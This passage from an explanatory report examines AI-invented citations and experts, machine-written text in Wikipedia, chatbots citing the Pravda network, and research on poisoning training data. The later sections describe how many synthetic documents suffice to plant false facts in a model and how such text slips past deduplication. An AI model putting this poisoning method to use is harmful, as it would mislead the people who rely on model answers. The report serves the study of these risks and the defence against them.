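Invented references were most common in the social sciences and computer science, and in papers whose wording suggested help from a language model. They were usually scattered among real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. Small teams and inexperienced authors were more likely to cite invented work. When invented references credited real researchers, those researchers tended to be prominent, with 69%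 more publications than researchers credited in comparable real references. An invented source for a new term may therefore carry a well-known researcher's name.

Checks before publication stopped only some of these references. arXiv's moderators, who do not routinely audit reference lists, let through an estimated 78.8% of them. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

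### Smaller counts and stricter definitions

Topaz and colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked 97.1 million references with an identifier such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). They counted a reference as fabricated if the identifier led to a different work and the title did not appear in the main databases. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 references checked. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in 370 for PubMed Central. Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare the two audits in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*.

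Both audits found a steep rise. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with a fabricated reference grew from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. This growth is too small to explain the gap between the two audits, much of which probably comes from their different definitions. Topaz's team left out references without identifiers. As Practical Neurology points out, it also estimated how many of its flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabrications it had missed, so its total is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' method can catch more, but anything besides fabrication that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise their estimate.

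Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, relied much more on checking by hand. They examined every paper from four high-performance computing conferences in both 2021 and 2025. A program flagged references without an exact match, and the researchers then looked for each one, checking the cited journal pages if necessary. They found no mysterious citations in the 2021 papers and 38 in the 2025 papers, where 13 of 353 papers had at least one. Some of the 38 were reworded titles of real papers, and the researchers could not prove that a language model had produced any of them. None of the papers disclosed using AI to generate citations, although all four conferences required authors to acknowledge its use.

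Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* how journalists at *Nature* worked with a company that screens references. The company's program ranked about 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They confirmed that 65 cited at least one publication that did not seem to exist, while 22 were false alarms and 13 remained unclear. If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference.

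### When the reference is real but garbled

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader's question prompted a recheck, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew that result and put the figure at 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. The original program had extracted references from PDF files, where missing spaces and stray text corrupted valid identifiers. None of the references it flagged was fabricated. It also failed to extract any references from 16 of the papers, including three of the four that did contain invented ones.

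The table compares the audits.

| Audit | Papers checked | Invented references, as a share of all references | Papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Four large collections, August 2025 | 0.21% to 1.91% | Up by 2 to 23 percentage points since before ChatGPT |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 | 0.004% of those with identifiers | 0.2% in 2025 |
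| Bienz and colleagues | Four computing conferences, 2025 | Not reported | 3.7%, including reworded titles |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | Not reported | At least 1.6% |
| İlter | 50 surveys about language models, 2025 to 2026 | 0.14% | 8% |

Zhao and colleagues partly avoid İlter's mistake, because extraction errors that were equally common before and after ChatGPT cancel out. Errors that models introduce into real references can still inflate the count. Guillaume Cabanac, who helped name tortured phrases, learned this year that an article in a dental journal had cited him for a paper he didn't recognise. The title resembled that of his 2021 preprint on those phrases, but the reference listed the journal as *Nature* and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the article told Naddaf and Quill that the "corrupted citation" came from a language model's suggestion.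 The journal corrected it in March. An audit that matches titles could count such a reference as invented, even though the work exists.

Automatic checkers wrongly flag many more real references. Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references, 33 of which had serious problems. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the other 71. Suppose it had the same error rates on 10,000 references of which 39 were invented, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. It would catch about 38 invented references and flag about 5,050 real ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged references would be invented. It might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary papers than on the test documents, but someone would still have to check the results by hand.

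Garbling can also introduce new wording. Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications combined parts of real publications. One, "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases", resembles a real paper by Schramowski and four colleagues, two of whom appear in the reference under altered names. The real title has the phrase "human-like biases of what is right and wrong to do" instead. A reader could easily take "value-based biases" for Schramowski's own term.

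### Experts who do not exist

Models invent experts as well as papers, and they often reuse the same names. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to make up researchers and other professionals. When asked for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its answers. When asked for two, it paired her with Marcus Chen in 23% of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its expert Aris Thorne 93% of the time. The Vasquez and Chen pair became rarer in later versions of Claude, and the four newest versions tested used it in 3% of answers or not at all.

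People have published these names as if they belonged to real experts. A website about volcanoes presents Vasquez and Chen as its team, and a clinic lists Vasquez among its staff with a stock photograph as her portrait. Real people certainly have these names, but Brzozowski and Chung found nobody with the name in the stated field and institution in the cases they describe. They collected 460 search results that mentioned both names, but this number does not measure how common the practice is because they had searched for the names.

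One model's habit can look like agreement among many sources. Suppose the owners of ten websites each ask the same model for a page that quotes a volcano expert, and several get the name Elena Vasquez. A reader who finds her on several unconnected sites will reasonably assume she is a recognised authority. By the formula for partly dependent sources, those sites may count as little more than one source, even though no owner copied another. Models might have equally strong habits when they name ideas, but Brzozowski and Chung tested only the names of people.

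Some of the invented experts are also listed as authors on papers. Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, issues DOIs for the papers people upload, so a DOI does not show that a journal reviewed the paper. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles they had seen in papers by invented authors, and found 1,655 records attributed to those journals. Websites under both names publish PDFs, but neither journal appears in Crossref, a large register of scholarly publications.

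The records give publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but timestamps that uploaders cannot change show that nearly all the DOIs date from March and April 2026. Such backdating could make a new term look years older than it is. Elena Vasquez, the most frequent author, appears on 77 records, under 5% of the total, and the other frequent authors did not have names that the models favoured in the tests. The backdating is therefore better documented than the involvement of language models. In May 2026, Semantic Scholar, one of the catalogues that Zhao and colleagues used, had not indexed any of the records.

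### A paper that Ben Williamson never wrote

In December 2025, the education researcher Ben Williamson found that a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits cited an article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". He describes this in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), a blog post that Andrew Pam reposted. The manuscript said the article had appeared in the *European Educational Research Journal* in 2021. When Williamson searched for the title, he found another version of the reference, which gave a different journal, the year 2022 and Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. He works on datafication and has written with Piattoeva, so the reference looked plausible.

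Tay reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar listed 43 citations of the article. Google Scholar can create an entry for a work it has never found, using only other papers' reference lists. Such an entry has a citation count but no abstract and usually no link to a text. An author who cites the work in good faith adds to the count, which makes the work look better established to the next author. Re-citation of this kind turns an error into citation laundering. Zhao and colleagues found that entries that match no real publication have multiplied since 2024.

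Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the fake article. The output described the article as real and linked to a page from a journal that had cited it, a case of circular citation. The paid version sometimes identified the article as fake because it found a social media post exposing it.

We don't know how many of the 43 citations are copies. Some may be fresh inventions, since models assemble references from familiar parts and can arrive at the same combination twice. A later study of the case, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice*, concluded that the different versions were predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. It also found an exact match for the most common version among ten AI-generated essays on the subject. Two papers with the same invented reference may therefore both have got it from a language model, even if neither author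 read the other's paper. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, which would point to human error, but Tay warns that they come from poor-quality sources whose dates may be wrong.

People have spread invented references without chatbots. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) describes one that the publisher Elsevier made up to show authors how to format a citation. Authors later cited it nearly 400 times.

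Bienz and colleagues found one cited title that matched no peer-reviewed publication, but someone had uploaded a paper with that title to ResearchGate, where anyone can post. The text was unfinished and had empty figures. It was uploaded on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and the same profile has since added 40 similar papers. A reviewer who searched only for the title would have found this paper and might not have checked further.

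Corrections have so far done little to stop later authors from copying invented references. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged were still in the literature without a correction.

### Invented sources and invented concepts

These audits counted references without classifying the claims they were meant to support. If an author cites an invented paper for the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, an editor could delete the reference without weakening the case, because plenty of real papers support the claim. But in a paper about algorithmic sanctuary zones, the invented reference may be the only reason to think that anyone else uses the term.

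Most invented references are probably about existing ideas, because models build them from real authors' names and familiar keywords. "Education governance" and "datafication" were established subjects that Williamson studied, so 43 citations of a nonexistent article attributed to him did not establish a new term.

At the rate estimated for arXiv, one reference in 250 is invented, which is reassuring for well-studied subjects. But a new term may have only three or four references, so a single invented one could be much of the evidence that the term is established. The average rate doesn't show how often this happens, because invented references may be more or less common for new terms than for old ones.

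None of these audits counted invented terms. Researchers could start with the unmatched titles that Zhao and colleagues collected, extract the technical phrases, and look for any that no real paper had used before. They would also have to read the papers that cite those titles, since an author can cite a title containing an invented phrase without using the phrase in their own text.

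## Wikipedia, AI-written websites and AI answers that cite one another

Someone who comes across an unfamiliar term is more likely to look it up on Wikipedia or ask a chatbot than to read a research paper, and either can lead to machine-written text. An editor may paste such text into a Wikipedia article or cite a machine-written website there. An AI answer engine may then cite the article or the website, somebody may publish a new page based on the answer, and another Wikipedia editor may cite that page. The term would then seem to have the support of an encyclopedia, several websites and a chatbot, even if they all relied on one text.

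Researchers have measured machine-written text in Wikipedia and counted Wikipedia's links to machine-written sites. The evidence that AI answers cite such pages comes from smaller tests, and very little evidence exists on how often people turn those answers into new pages.

### Machine text in Wikipedia articles

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) gave an early estimate of the share of new Wikipedia articles that were AI-generated. The researchers ran two AI detectors, programs meant to detect text written by language models, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector's score cut-off to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people wrote with language models. GPTZero, a commercial detector, flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36%. Subtracting the 1% expected from error left an estimate of 4.36%.

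With that error rate, GPTZero would wrongly flag about 29 of 2,909 human-written articles, so nearly one in five of the 156 it flagged could be a false alarm. The other detector, Binoculars, flagged 96 articles, 45 of which were also on GPTZero's list. If the two detectors had picked articles at random, only about five would have been on both lists. None of the older articles was on both. An article that both detectors flag is therefore very likely to contain machine text, but the evidence is weaker when only one flags it.

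Detectors also miss some machine-generated text, and Brooks and colleagues did not try to estimate how much. Translation causes a different problem. Binoculars flagged 57 articles by one prolific contributor to the Italian Wikipedia, who had noted that they were translated from the French Wikipedia. A program may have produced the Italian wording, but people could still have written the originals and checked their sources.

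Brooks and colleagues read the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged and looked up who had created them. Eight promoted businesses, websites or other organisations, and eight argued for one side of a political subject. One user changed the recorded outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and, about an hour later, created a machine-written article about it. The new article made that framing look like settled history until moderators deleted it. Other flagged articles had good references and seemed to come from people who knew a lot about subjects such as fungi or snakes and had used a model to help them write.

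More recent estimates are higher. An October 2026 IEEE Spectrum interview with Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup, gives the machine-written share of new articles and drafts as about 20% in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 figure because they include drafts, which may never become articles. The estimate may have fallen in early 2026 because fewer people were pasting in machine text, or because the text had become harder to recognise.

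The detectors and these estimates don't measure whether the text was accurate. The best evidence on that comes from Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Wiki Education, a charity that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. Its staff used a detector called Pangram to check 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022, and it flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources.

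They expected to find many references to works that don't exist, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two thirds had a different fault, in which plausible sentences cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a reference had this problem. The sentences were not necessarily false, but readers could not verify them from the references.

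Citing a real source that doesn't support the text could make a new term look established, and this is harder to detect than an invented reference. Suppose an article on privacy says that campaigners call places without sensors "algorithmic sanctuary zones", and cites a real book about surveillance that never uses the phrase. An editor will find the book in a library catalogue, but has to read it, or at least search its text, to discover that the phrase is missing. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the cleanup of AI-written Wikipedia articles, describes a similar fault in a machine-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage's German and French sources existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

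Newer models do not seem to have solved this. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a panel discussion held that September. Sage Ross, the charity's chief technology officer, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a specific claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks ...". Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, had found something unverifiable in every piece of student work that Pangram had flagged. These are experienced people's impressions rather than a new count.

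Pangram seems to raise few false alarms on ordinary paragraphs. Researchers tested it on student edits made from 2015 up to the release of ChatGPT, and it classified all of them as human writing. It did worse on bibliographies and outlines, which contain little continuous prose. Tests on old text can't show how much new machine text the detector misses, so the count of 178 may be too low.

### Machine-written sites among the references

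Wikipedia editors who write every word themselves can still bring in machine text by relying on it as a source. The Pew Research Center estimates that about one in ten web pages shows signs of AI writing, as does one in three pages published since ChatGPT's release (reported in Bada, 2026, *L'IA envahit le web moins vite que prévu*). The first figure is well below the one in four that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimated for crawlable pages, perhaps because the two studies sampled different pages. Neither study's estimates show how many of these pages Wikipedia editors cite.

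The best evidence of Wikipedia citing AI-written websites comes from the French news site Next. On November 12, 2026, it announced a partnership with Wikimédia France, an association that supports Wikipedia. According to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a summary of Next's report, French Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references and footnotes to 2,187 of the roughly 20,000 French-language news sites that Next had judged to be largely machine-written. The cited sites make up about one in nine of those on Next's list and average about 14 references each.

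*IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), a joint article by Next and Wikimédia France, describes how Next identifies AI-written websites by eye rather than relying on a detector's score. Next had found 1,000 by January 2025 and has now found nearly 20,000. Its free browser extension warns people when they open a listed site and lets them report others. Next has received more than 5,000 reports.

Next has some evidence that judging by eye does not wrongly flag sites that merely publish dull prose. In 2025 it gave Wikipedia's volunteers a list of just over 800 listed sites that the encyclopedia cited, and their checks found no false positives. Those checks don't cover the rest of the 2,187. The standard may also have changed. In December 2025, Next (2025) described the 8,900 sites then on its list as "wholly or partly" machine-generated, while the 2026 announcement calls them mostly machine-generated.

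A statement that cites one of the 30,000 references can still be true, because many machine-written news sites rewrite real reports, but in those cases the cited page adds no evidence. Some references may have been added before the machine text, if somebody later bought an abandoned news site and refilled it. French Wikipedia also has more than 2.5 million articles, so there is less than one such reference for every 80 articles.

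The sites also often share owners. Next found that 251 of its listed sites had been among the 1,000 that Google Discover recommended most. These 251 sites belonged to 85 publishers, an average of about three each. A careful editor could cite three news sites for a new term and still be relying on one company.

These sites also reach ordinary readers. According to Truong, the audience-research company Médiamétrie found that about 25% of French people visited the 250 most popular of them in October 2025, and nearly 40% did in April 2026. Wikipedia's editors look for sources on the same web and may be less inclined to question a site they have seen several times.

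### What AI answers cite

At Wiki Education's panel, Ross said that chatbots take up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so people who want to promote something have begun to target even obscure articles. They once had to learn Wikipedia's neutral tone, but a model can now imitate it for them. An unsupported term could therefore reach a chatbot's users before a volunteer checks the edit, although nobody at the panel gave figures for how often this happens.

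AI answers cite machine-written websites too. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in October 2025 that about 18% of the articles ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were machine-written. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on how to appear in search results and AI answers. Its estimate also relies on an AI detector, which can misclassify articles, and doesn't measure whether the answers were wrong.

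In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model, as a rival to Wikipedia. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, on subjects such as Iranian institutions and the historian Richard Evans. ChatGPT did not cite it when the newspaper asked about well-known falsehoods, such as those about HIV. The test was small and journalists chose the questions, so it cannot show how common such citations are. But the pattern is consistent with ChatGPT citing Grokipedia mainly when it had few other pages to choose from.

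Grokipedia adapted some of its early articles from Wikipedia. Someone who found the same term in both might think the second confirmed the first. Readers made this mistake when *New World Encyclopedia* kept its copy of Wikipedia's sentence about a "fluffle" of rabbits. An AI answer that linked to both encyclopedias would make the mistake easier, because the reader would see two sources but not that one had copied the other.

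AI answers have also described a "September 2025 Perspective" update to Google's search rankings, which Google never made. For most traced terms, there is some doubt about whether a page's author had independent grounds for using them. But nobody can have independent grounds for reporting an update that didn't happen, so everyone who reported this one either made it up or relied, directly or indirectly, on someone who did.

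Anyone who doubted the update could have checked Google's published list of ranking updates. People who work in search marketing know about the list, but someone who asked a chatbot for recent news would have had no reason to consult it.

### From an answer to a new page

The last link is the hardest to observe because AI companies do not publish their users' conversations, and bloggers who paste an answer into a post seldom say so. The growth of Next's list does not show whether publishers are copying AI answers, because a publisher can have a model rewrite a newspaper article without using an answer engine.

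Wikipedia offers a little indirect evidence, since its software keeps every version of an article. Wiki Education found that the AI detector Pangram had flagged some drafts because students had copied in a section of an existing Wikipedia article to work on, and that section was already machine-written. The students had not used a chatbot, and presumably took the section for ordinary encyclopedia text. Brooks and colleagues note that editors can also spread a machine-written article by translating it into other languages. In both cases, people reuse machine text without knowing where it came from. Yi Liu's simulation of recirculated articles suggests that a claim can survive such reuse even when no writer endorses it.

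### Russian propaganda: flooding or data voids

The Pravda network, a group of about 90 pro-Russian sites, is the most closely studied example of pages that reach Wikipedia, other websites and AI answers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, reports in *Link by link* (2025) that the network has published more than six million articles since 2014, mostly republished from Telegram channels and Russian state media. The network relies heavily on machine translation.

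*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to the Pravda network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) made the count with the Finnish company CheckFirst. Of the links, 922 were in Russian, 580 in Ukrainian and 133 in English. DFRLab describes the pattern as strategic, but a count of links does not show who added them or why. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, many of the articles with these links documented Russian military losses, an unlikely subject for Kremlin propaganda, so some editors may have cited the sites because they were convenient.

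Other websites also link to the Pravda network. ISD found links from 919 sites between July 2024 and July 2025 and examined one page from each of the 303 that published in English. Of these pages, 81%, including some from major news organisations, treated the Pravda article as a credible source, and only 3% explained that it belonged to a Russian-aligned operation. ISD adds that search engines treat a link as a sign of trust even if the page disputes the article, so linking to an article to debunk its claim can make the claim easier to find.

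Researchers disagree about how this has affected AI answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) describes the more alarming account, from the company NewsGuard. According to NewsGuard, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and leading chatbots repeated its claims in 33% of their responses to the company's questions. On this account, the network publishes so much in order to reach language models more than people, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

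In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue that the chatbots used these sites mainly because they could find little else. They object that NewsGuard did not release its full set of questions, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test, asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for a total of 416 responses.

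Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. How often responses cited these sites depended heavily on the type of question. The test's design determines the numbers of responses in this table.

| Type of question | Questions | Responses | Responses citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda articles | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
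| Broad claims that the press had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced citations for every type of question, whereas data voids would produce them only for obscure ones. Their result fits the data-void explanation, but the test was small, with only three broad questions. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, so the result mainly reflects how one product searched the web on one day.

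Only four of the 34 chatbot responses used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to a disinformation campaign. But about a third of them presented the Pravda article as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes an invented claim look like one side of a real dispute.

The two explanations can be reconciled, because a data void is a condition that helps a publisher's flooding work. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes grooming as an attempt to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. Riddle concludes that the new results do not contradict NewsGuard's, since propaganda does best on obscure subjects. If a publisher floods the web with pages on thousands of minor topics, we would expect chatbots to cite those pages on minor topics but not on others, which is what Alyukov and colleagues found.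 Their test is good evidence that flooding achieved little on well-covered subjects, but weak evidence about whether anyone was trying to influence chatbots.

Intent matters more when deciding how to respond. Lawfare distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems from stories that end up in search results and AI answers simply because they spread so widely through fringe sites. A company could block the sites behind a deliberate campaign, but blocking would do less about a story that hundreds of unconnected sites had already copied.

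The grooming charge also concerns training data, which a test of chatbots with web search can't examine properly. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched the Common Crawl web archive, a common source of training data. The archive contained 37 English-language articles from the network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The later figure equals only about one in 50,000 of the items in a single monthly release. DFRLab also notes that developers filter the archive, so a page's presence there does not prove that a model learned from it.

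The amount of archived text alone did not predict what one older model, Meta's Llama 3.1, had learned. When DFRLab gave it the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

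Somebody promoting a new term would need far fewer pages than the Pravda network publishes. A new term starts as a data void, meaning that searches for it return little or nothing, and Guerra and colleagues got invented content into AI answers with a single page per topic. Publishing large numbers of pages matters more to somebody who wants to change the framing of a subject that other people are already writing about.

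### The defences and their record

Wikipedia's policies forbid the simplest form of circular citation, in which an article cites Wikipedia itself or a website that copies it. The ban works when an editor recognises the copy, but it is much harder to apply when a machine-written page rewords a Wikipedia article without mentioning it, or when a news site takes a term from a chatbot that took it from Wikipedia.

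In March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia voted 44 to 2 for a guideline that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, except for basic copy-editing of an editor's own text and for translation. The guideline does not cover which websites editors cite, so an editor who summarises a machine-written news site in their own words does not break it, though they may break the older rules on reliable sources. Each language edition sets its own rules.

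Wikipedia administrators can delete the worst machine-generated articles without the usual discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reason, which is that people can produce bogus articles faster than volunteers can debate them. The article must show clear signs of machine generation, and 林 reports that a high score from a detector is not enough. This protects people whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, but it leaves more of the work to volunteers.

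The volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup, which began in 2023, look for suspicious wording and then check whether the cited sources support it. If they find a problem, their guide recommends looking at the other recent edits of whoever added the text. It also recommends talking to that person first, since many newcomers do not know the rules. The work is slow enough that Wiki Education needed half its staff for a month to deal with 178 articles. When it proposed deleting some of the worst, other editors objected and kept several.

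Catching machine text early seems to work better. In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education checked participants' edits almost as they made them and emailed anyone whose text Pangram had flagged. Based on earlier terms, it had projected that about 25% of participants would add machine text to live articles, but only 5% did, and its staff removed all the problematic text. There was no comparison group, so the emails may not explain the whole difference. The method also requires staff who know who the new editors are and can contact them, which Wikipedia as a whole lacks.

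Next and Wikimédia France have asked volunteers to clean up Wikipedia references to 31 machine-written sites during December 2026, one for each day. At that rate, it would take nearly six years to deal with all 2,187, and Next's list has more than doubled in under a year. The campaign could achieve more than this suggests if volunteers start with the most cited sites. The partners also hope to stop editors from adding such references.

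AI and search companies can act more quickly because they can exclude a website from every answer at once. DFRLab considers this a workable remedy for known propaganda sites in search results. It is less useful against publishers who keep opening new sites, and Google's Discover service had recommended hundreds of the sites on Next's list. When the Guardian asked about Grokipedia, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's search draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints and filters out links associated with serious harm. Such a filter is unlikely to exclude a harmless-sounding term that has no basis.

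Alyukov and colleagues suggest a more direct defence. Some search engines already warn people, though inconsistently, when a query has few reliable results, and companies could pass these warnings to the language models that use their search results. A chatbot could then tell the user that it had found the term on only two websites. This would help with new terms in particular, because nobody would have to decide in advance which sites are bad.

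### No term followed all the way round

No published case follows a single term around the full loop of Wikipedia, AI-written websites and AI answers. People copied "fluffle" from Wikipedia to other websites and back, with no AI answer involved. Bixonimania spread from preprints to chatbots' answers and a medical journal, but Wikipedia covers it as a hoax. DFRLab found Pravda sites in both Wikipedia's references and chatbots' answers, but did not show that the chatbots had found them through Wikipedia.

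A complete trace would need a dated record of every step. Wikipedia provides one for its own articles, and web archives preserve many other pages, but nobody outside the chatbot companies has a record of what chatbots told their users. Researchers can't reliably reconstruct those answers by asking the same questions later, because the answers vary. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions to Gemini on the same day, its answers differed on whether they supported the false claim in 17% of comparisons.

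Researchers could study how terms spread from Wikipedia by following those that volunteers find in machine-written passages and cannot trace to any source. Planting a term themselves would mislead the public and break the site's rules. The edit history would show when each term appeared and when a volunteer removed it. Researchers could put the same questions to several answer engines every day and search for new pages that use the term, to see whether it reached the answers, whether other writers adopted it, and whether it returned to Wikipedia with a reference.

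## What repeated terms do to later models

If the seller of the supplement Ulvexa takes down the pages about it, an AI answer engine that once described it may find nothing. A language model that learned the name in training can still describe it, because training stores what a model learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights contain no separate entry for Ulvexa that a developer could delete. A reader who asks the model about the supplement gets a definition with no page to check.

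Most commercial chatbots combine what they learned in training with web search, so users can't easily tell where a definition came from. To find out, researchers have to test a model without search, as Snoswell and colleagues did for "vegetative electron microscopy".

Deleting a page can keep a term out of future models only if no copy survives. Common Crawl keeps its old collections of web pages, and a developer may train a model on them years after the original pages are deleted.

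### Copies in the training data

During training, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next word of a passage, then adjusts the weights to make the actual word a little more probable. If 50 pages contain the sentence "Ulvexa calms restless children", the program makes these adjustments for it 50 times, whether 50 people wrote the sentence or one seller did. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models reproduced a passage about 1,000 times as often, on average, when it appeared ten times in their training data as when it appeared once.

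Developers usually remove duplicates before training, which makes models much less likely to reproduce passages word for word. A program that looks for long matching passages would probably catch *New World Encyclopedia*'s copy of the Wikipedia article about rabbits, but it would miss a blogger's paraphrase of the seller's page. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added a filter for duplicate documents to a typical cleaning process, and the same amount of their test text survived. The test text consisted of short passages on otherwise different pages, so a filter that compares whole documents had little to match.

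A stricter filter could compare meanings instead of wording, but it would also flag matching definitions that authors wrote independently as duplicates. Such agreement is the best evidence that a term is established.

### How deeply a planted fact takes hold

Researchers can measure what models learn from repeated claims by supplying the training documents themselves. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic documents, which are machine-written texts made to train a model, often to teach it a chosen fact or attitude. For each of 24 false facts, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the fact as true. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and further trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished model, on the mixture.

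One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. A model might repeat that sentence without using it elsewhere, so the researchers tested whether it affected other answers. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out.

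They then challenged the claim. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the claim, and had a Claude model argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, they examined the model's internal activity with probes, simple programs that learn to tell from this activity whether a model is processing a true or false statement.

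The trained models held on to most of the planted facts when challenged. In the debates, they often tried to persuade the Claude model that it was wrong. Models given a false fact only in their instructions also used it, but often dropped it when challenged. Longer reasoning made little difference to a trained version of Qwen3-32B, which rarely changed its position partway through.

Models accepted claims less consistently when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Results from the strictest probes, run on a smaller Llama model, also depended on how plausible the claim was.

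| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probes tell it from a true statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Technical detail | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
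| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

A "yes" in the table does not prove that the model doubted the fact. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected those words instead.

Nothing in a model's earlier training contradicts a newly invented term, just as nothing contradicts a false report of a recent event. New terms should therefore be among the easier things to plant in a model. However, Slocum and colleagues planted detailed claims, mostly about existing things, and did not study new words separately.

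The false answers typically began to appear with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. When the researchers fixed the total at 40,000 and asked about the fact directly, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents. Variety helped much more when the answer depended on the fact indirectly. Reworded copies of the seller's page might therefore be enough to teach a model to define Ulvexa, but teaching it to recommend Ulvexa to a parent who had not mentioned it might take news stories, manuals and forum posts.

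The apparent credibility of the documents mattered little. The model learned the false facts about equally well whether the researchers replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones or fictional ones, or removed them. By contrast, the models that Schuster and colleagues tested generally preferred a government agency's table to a social media user's when both were in the prompt. An invented expert on a web page may therefore have more influence on an answer engine that retrieves the page than on a model trained on it.

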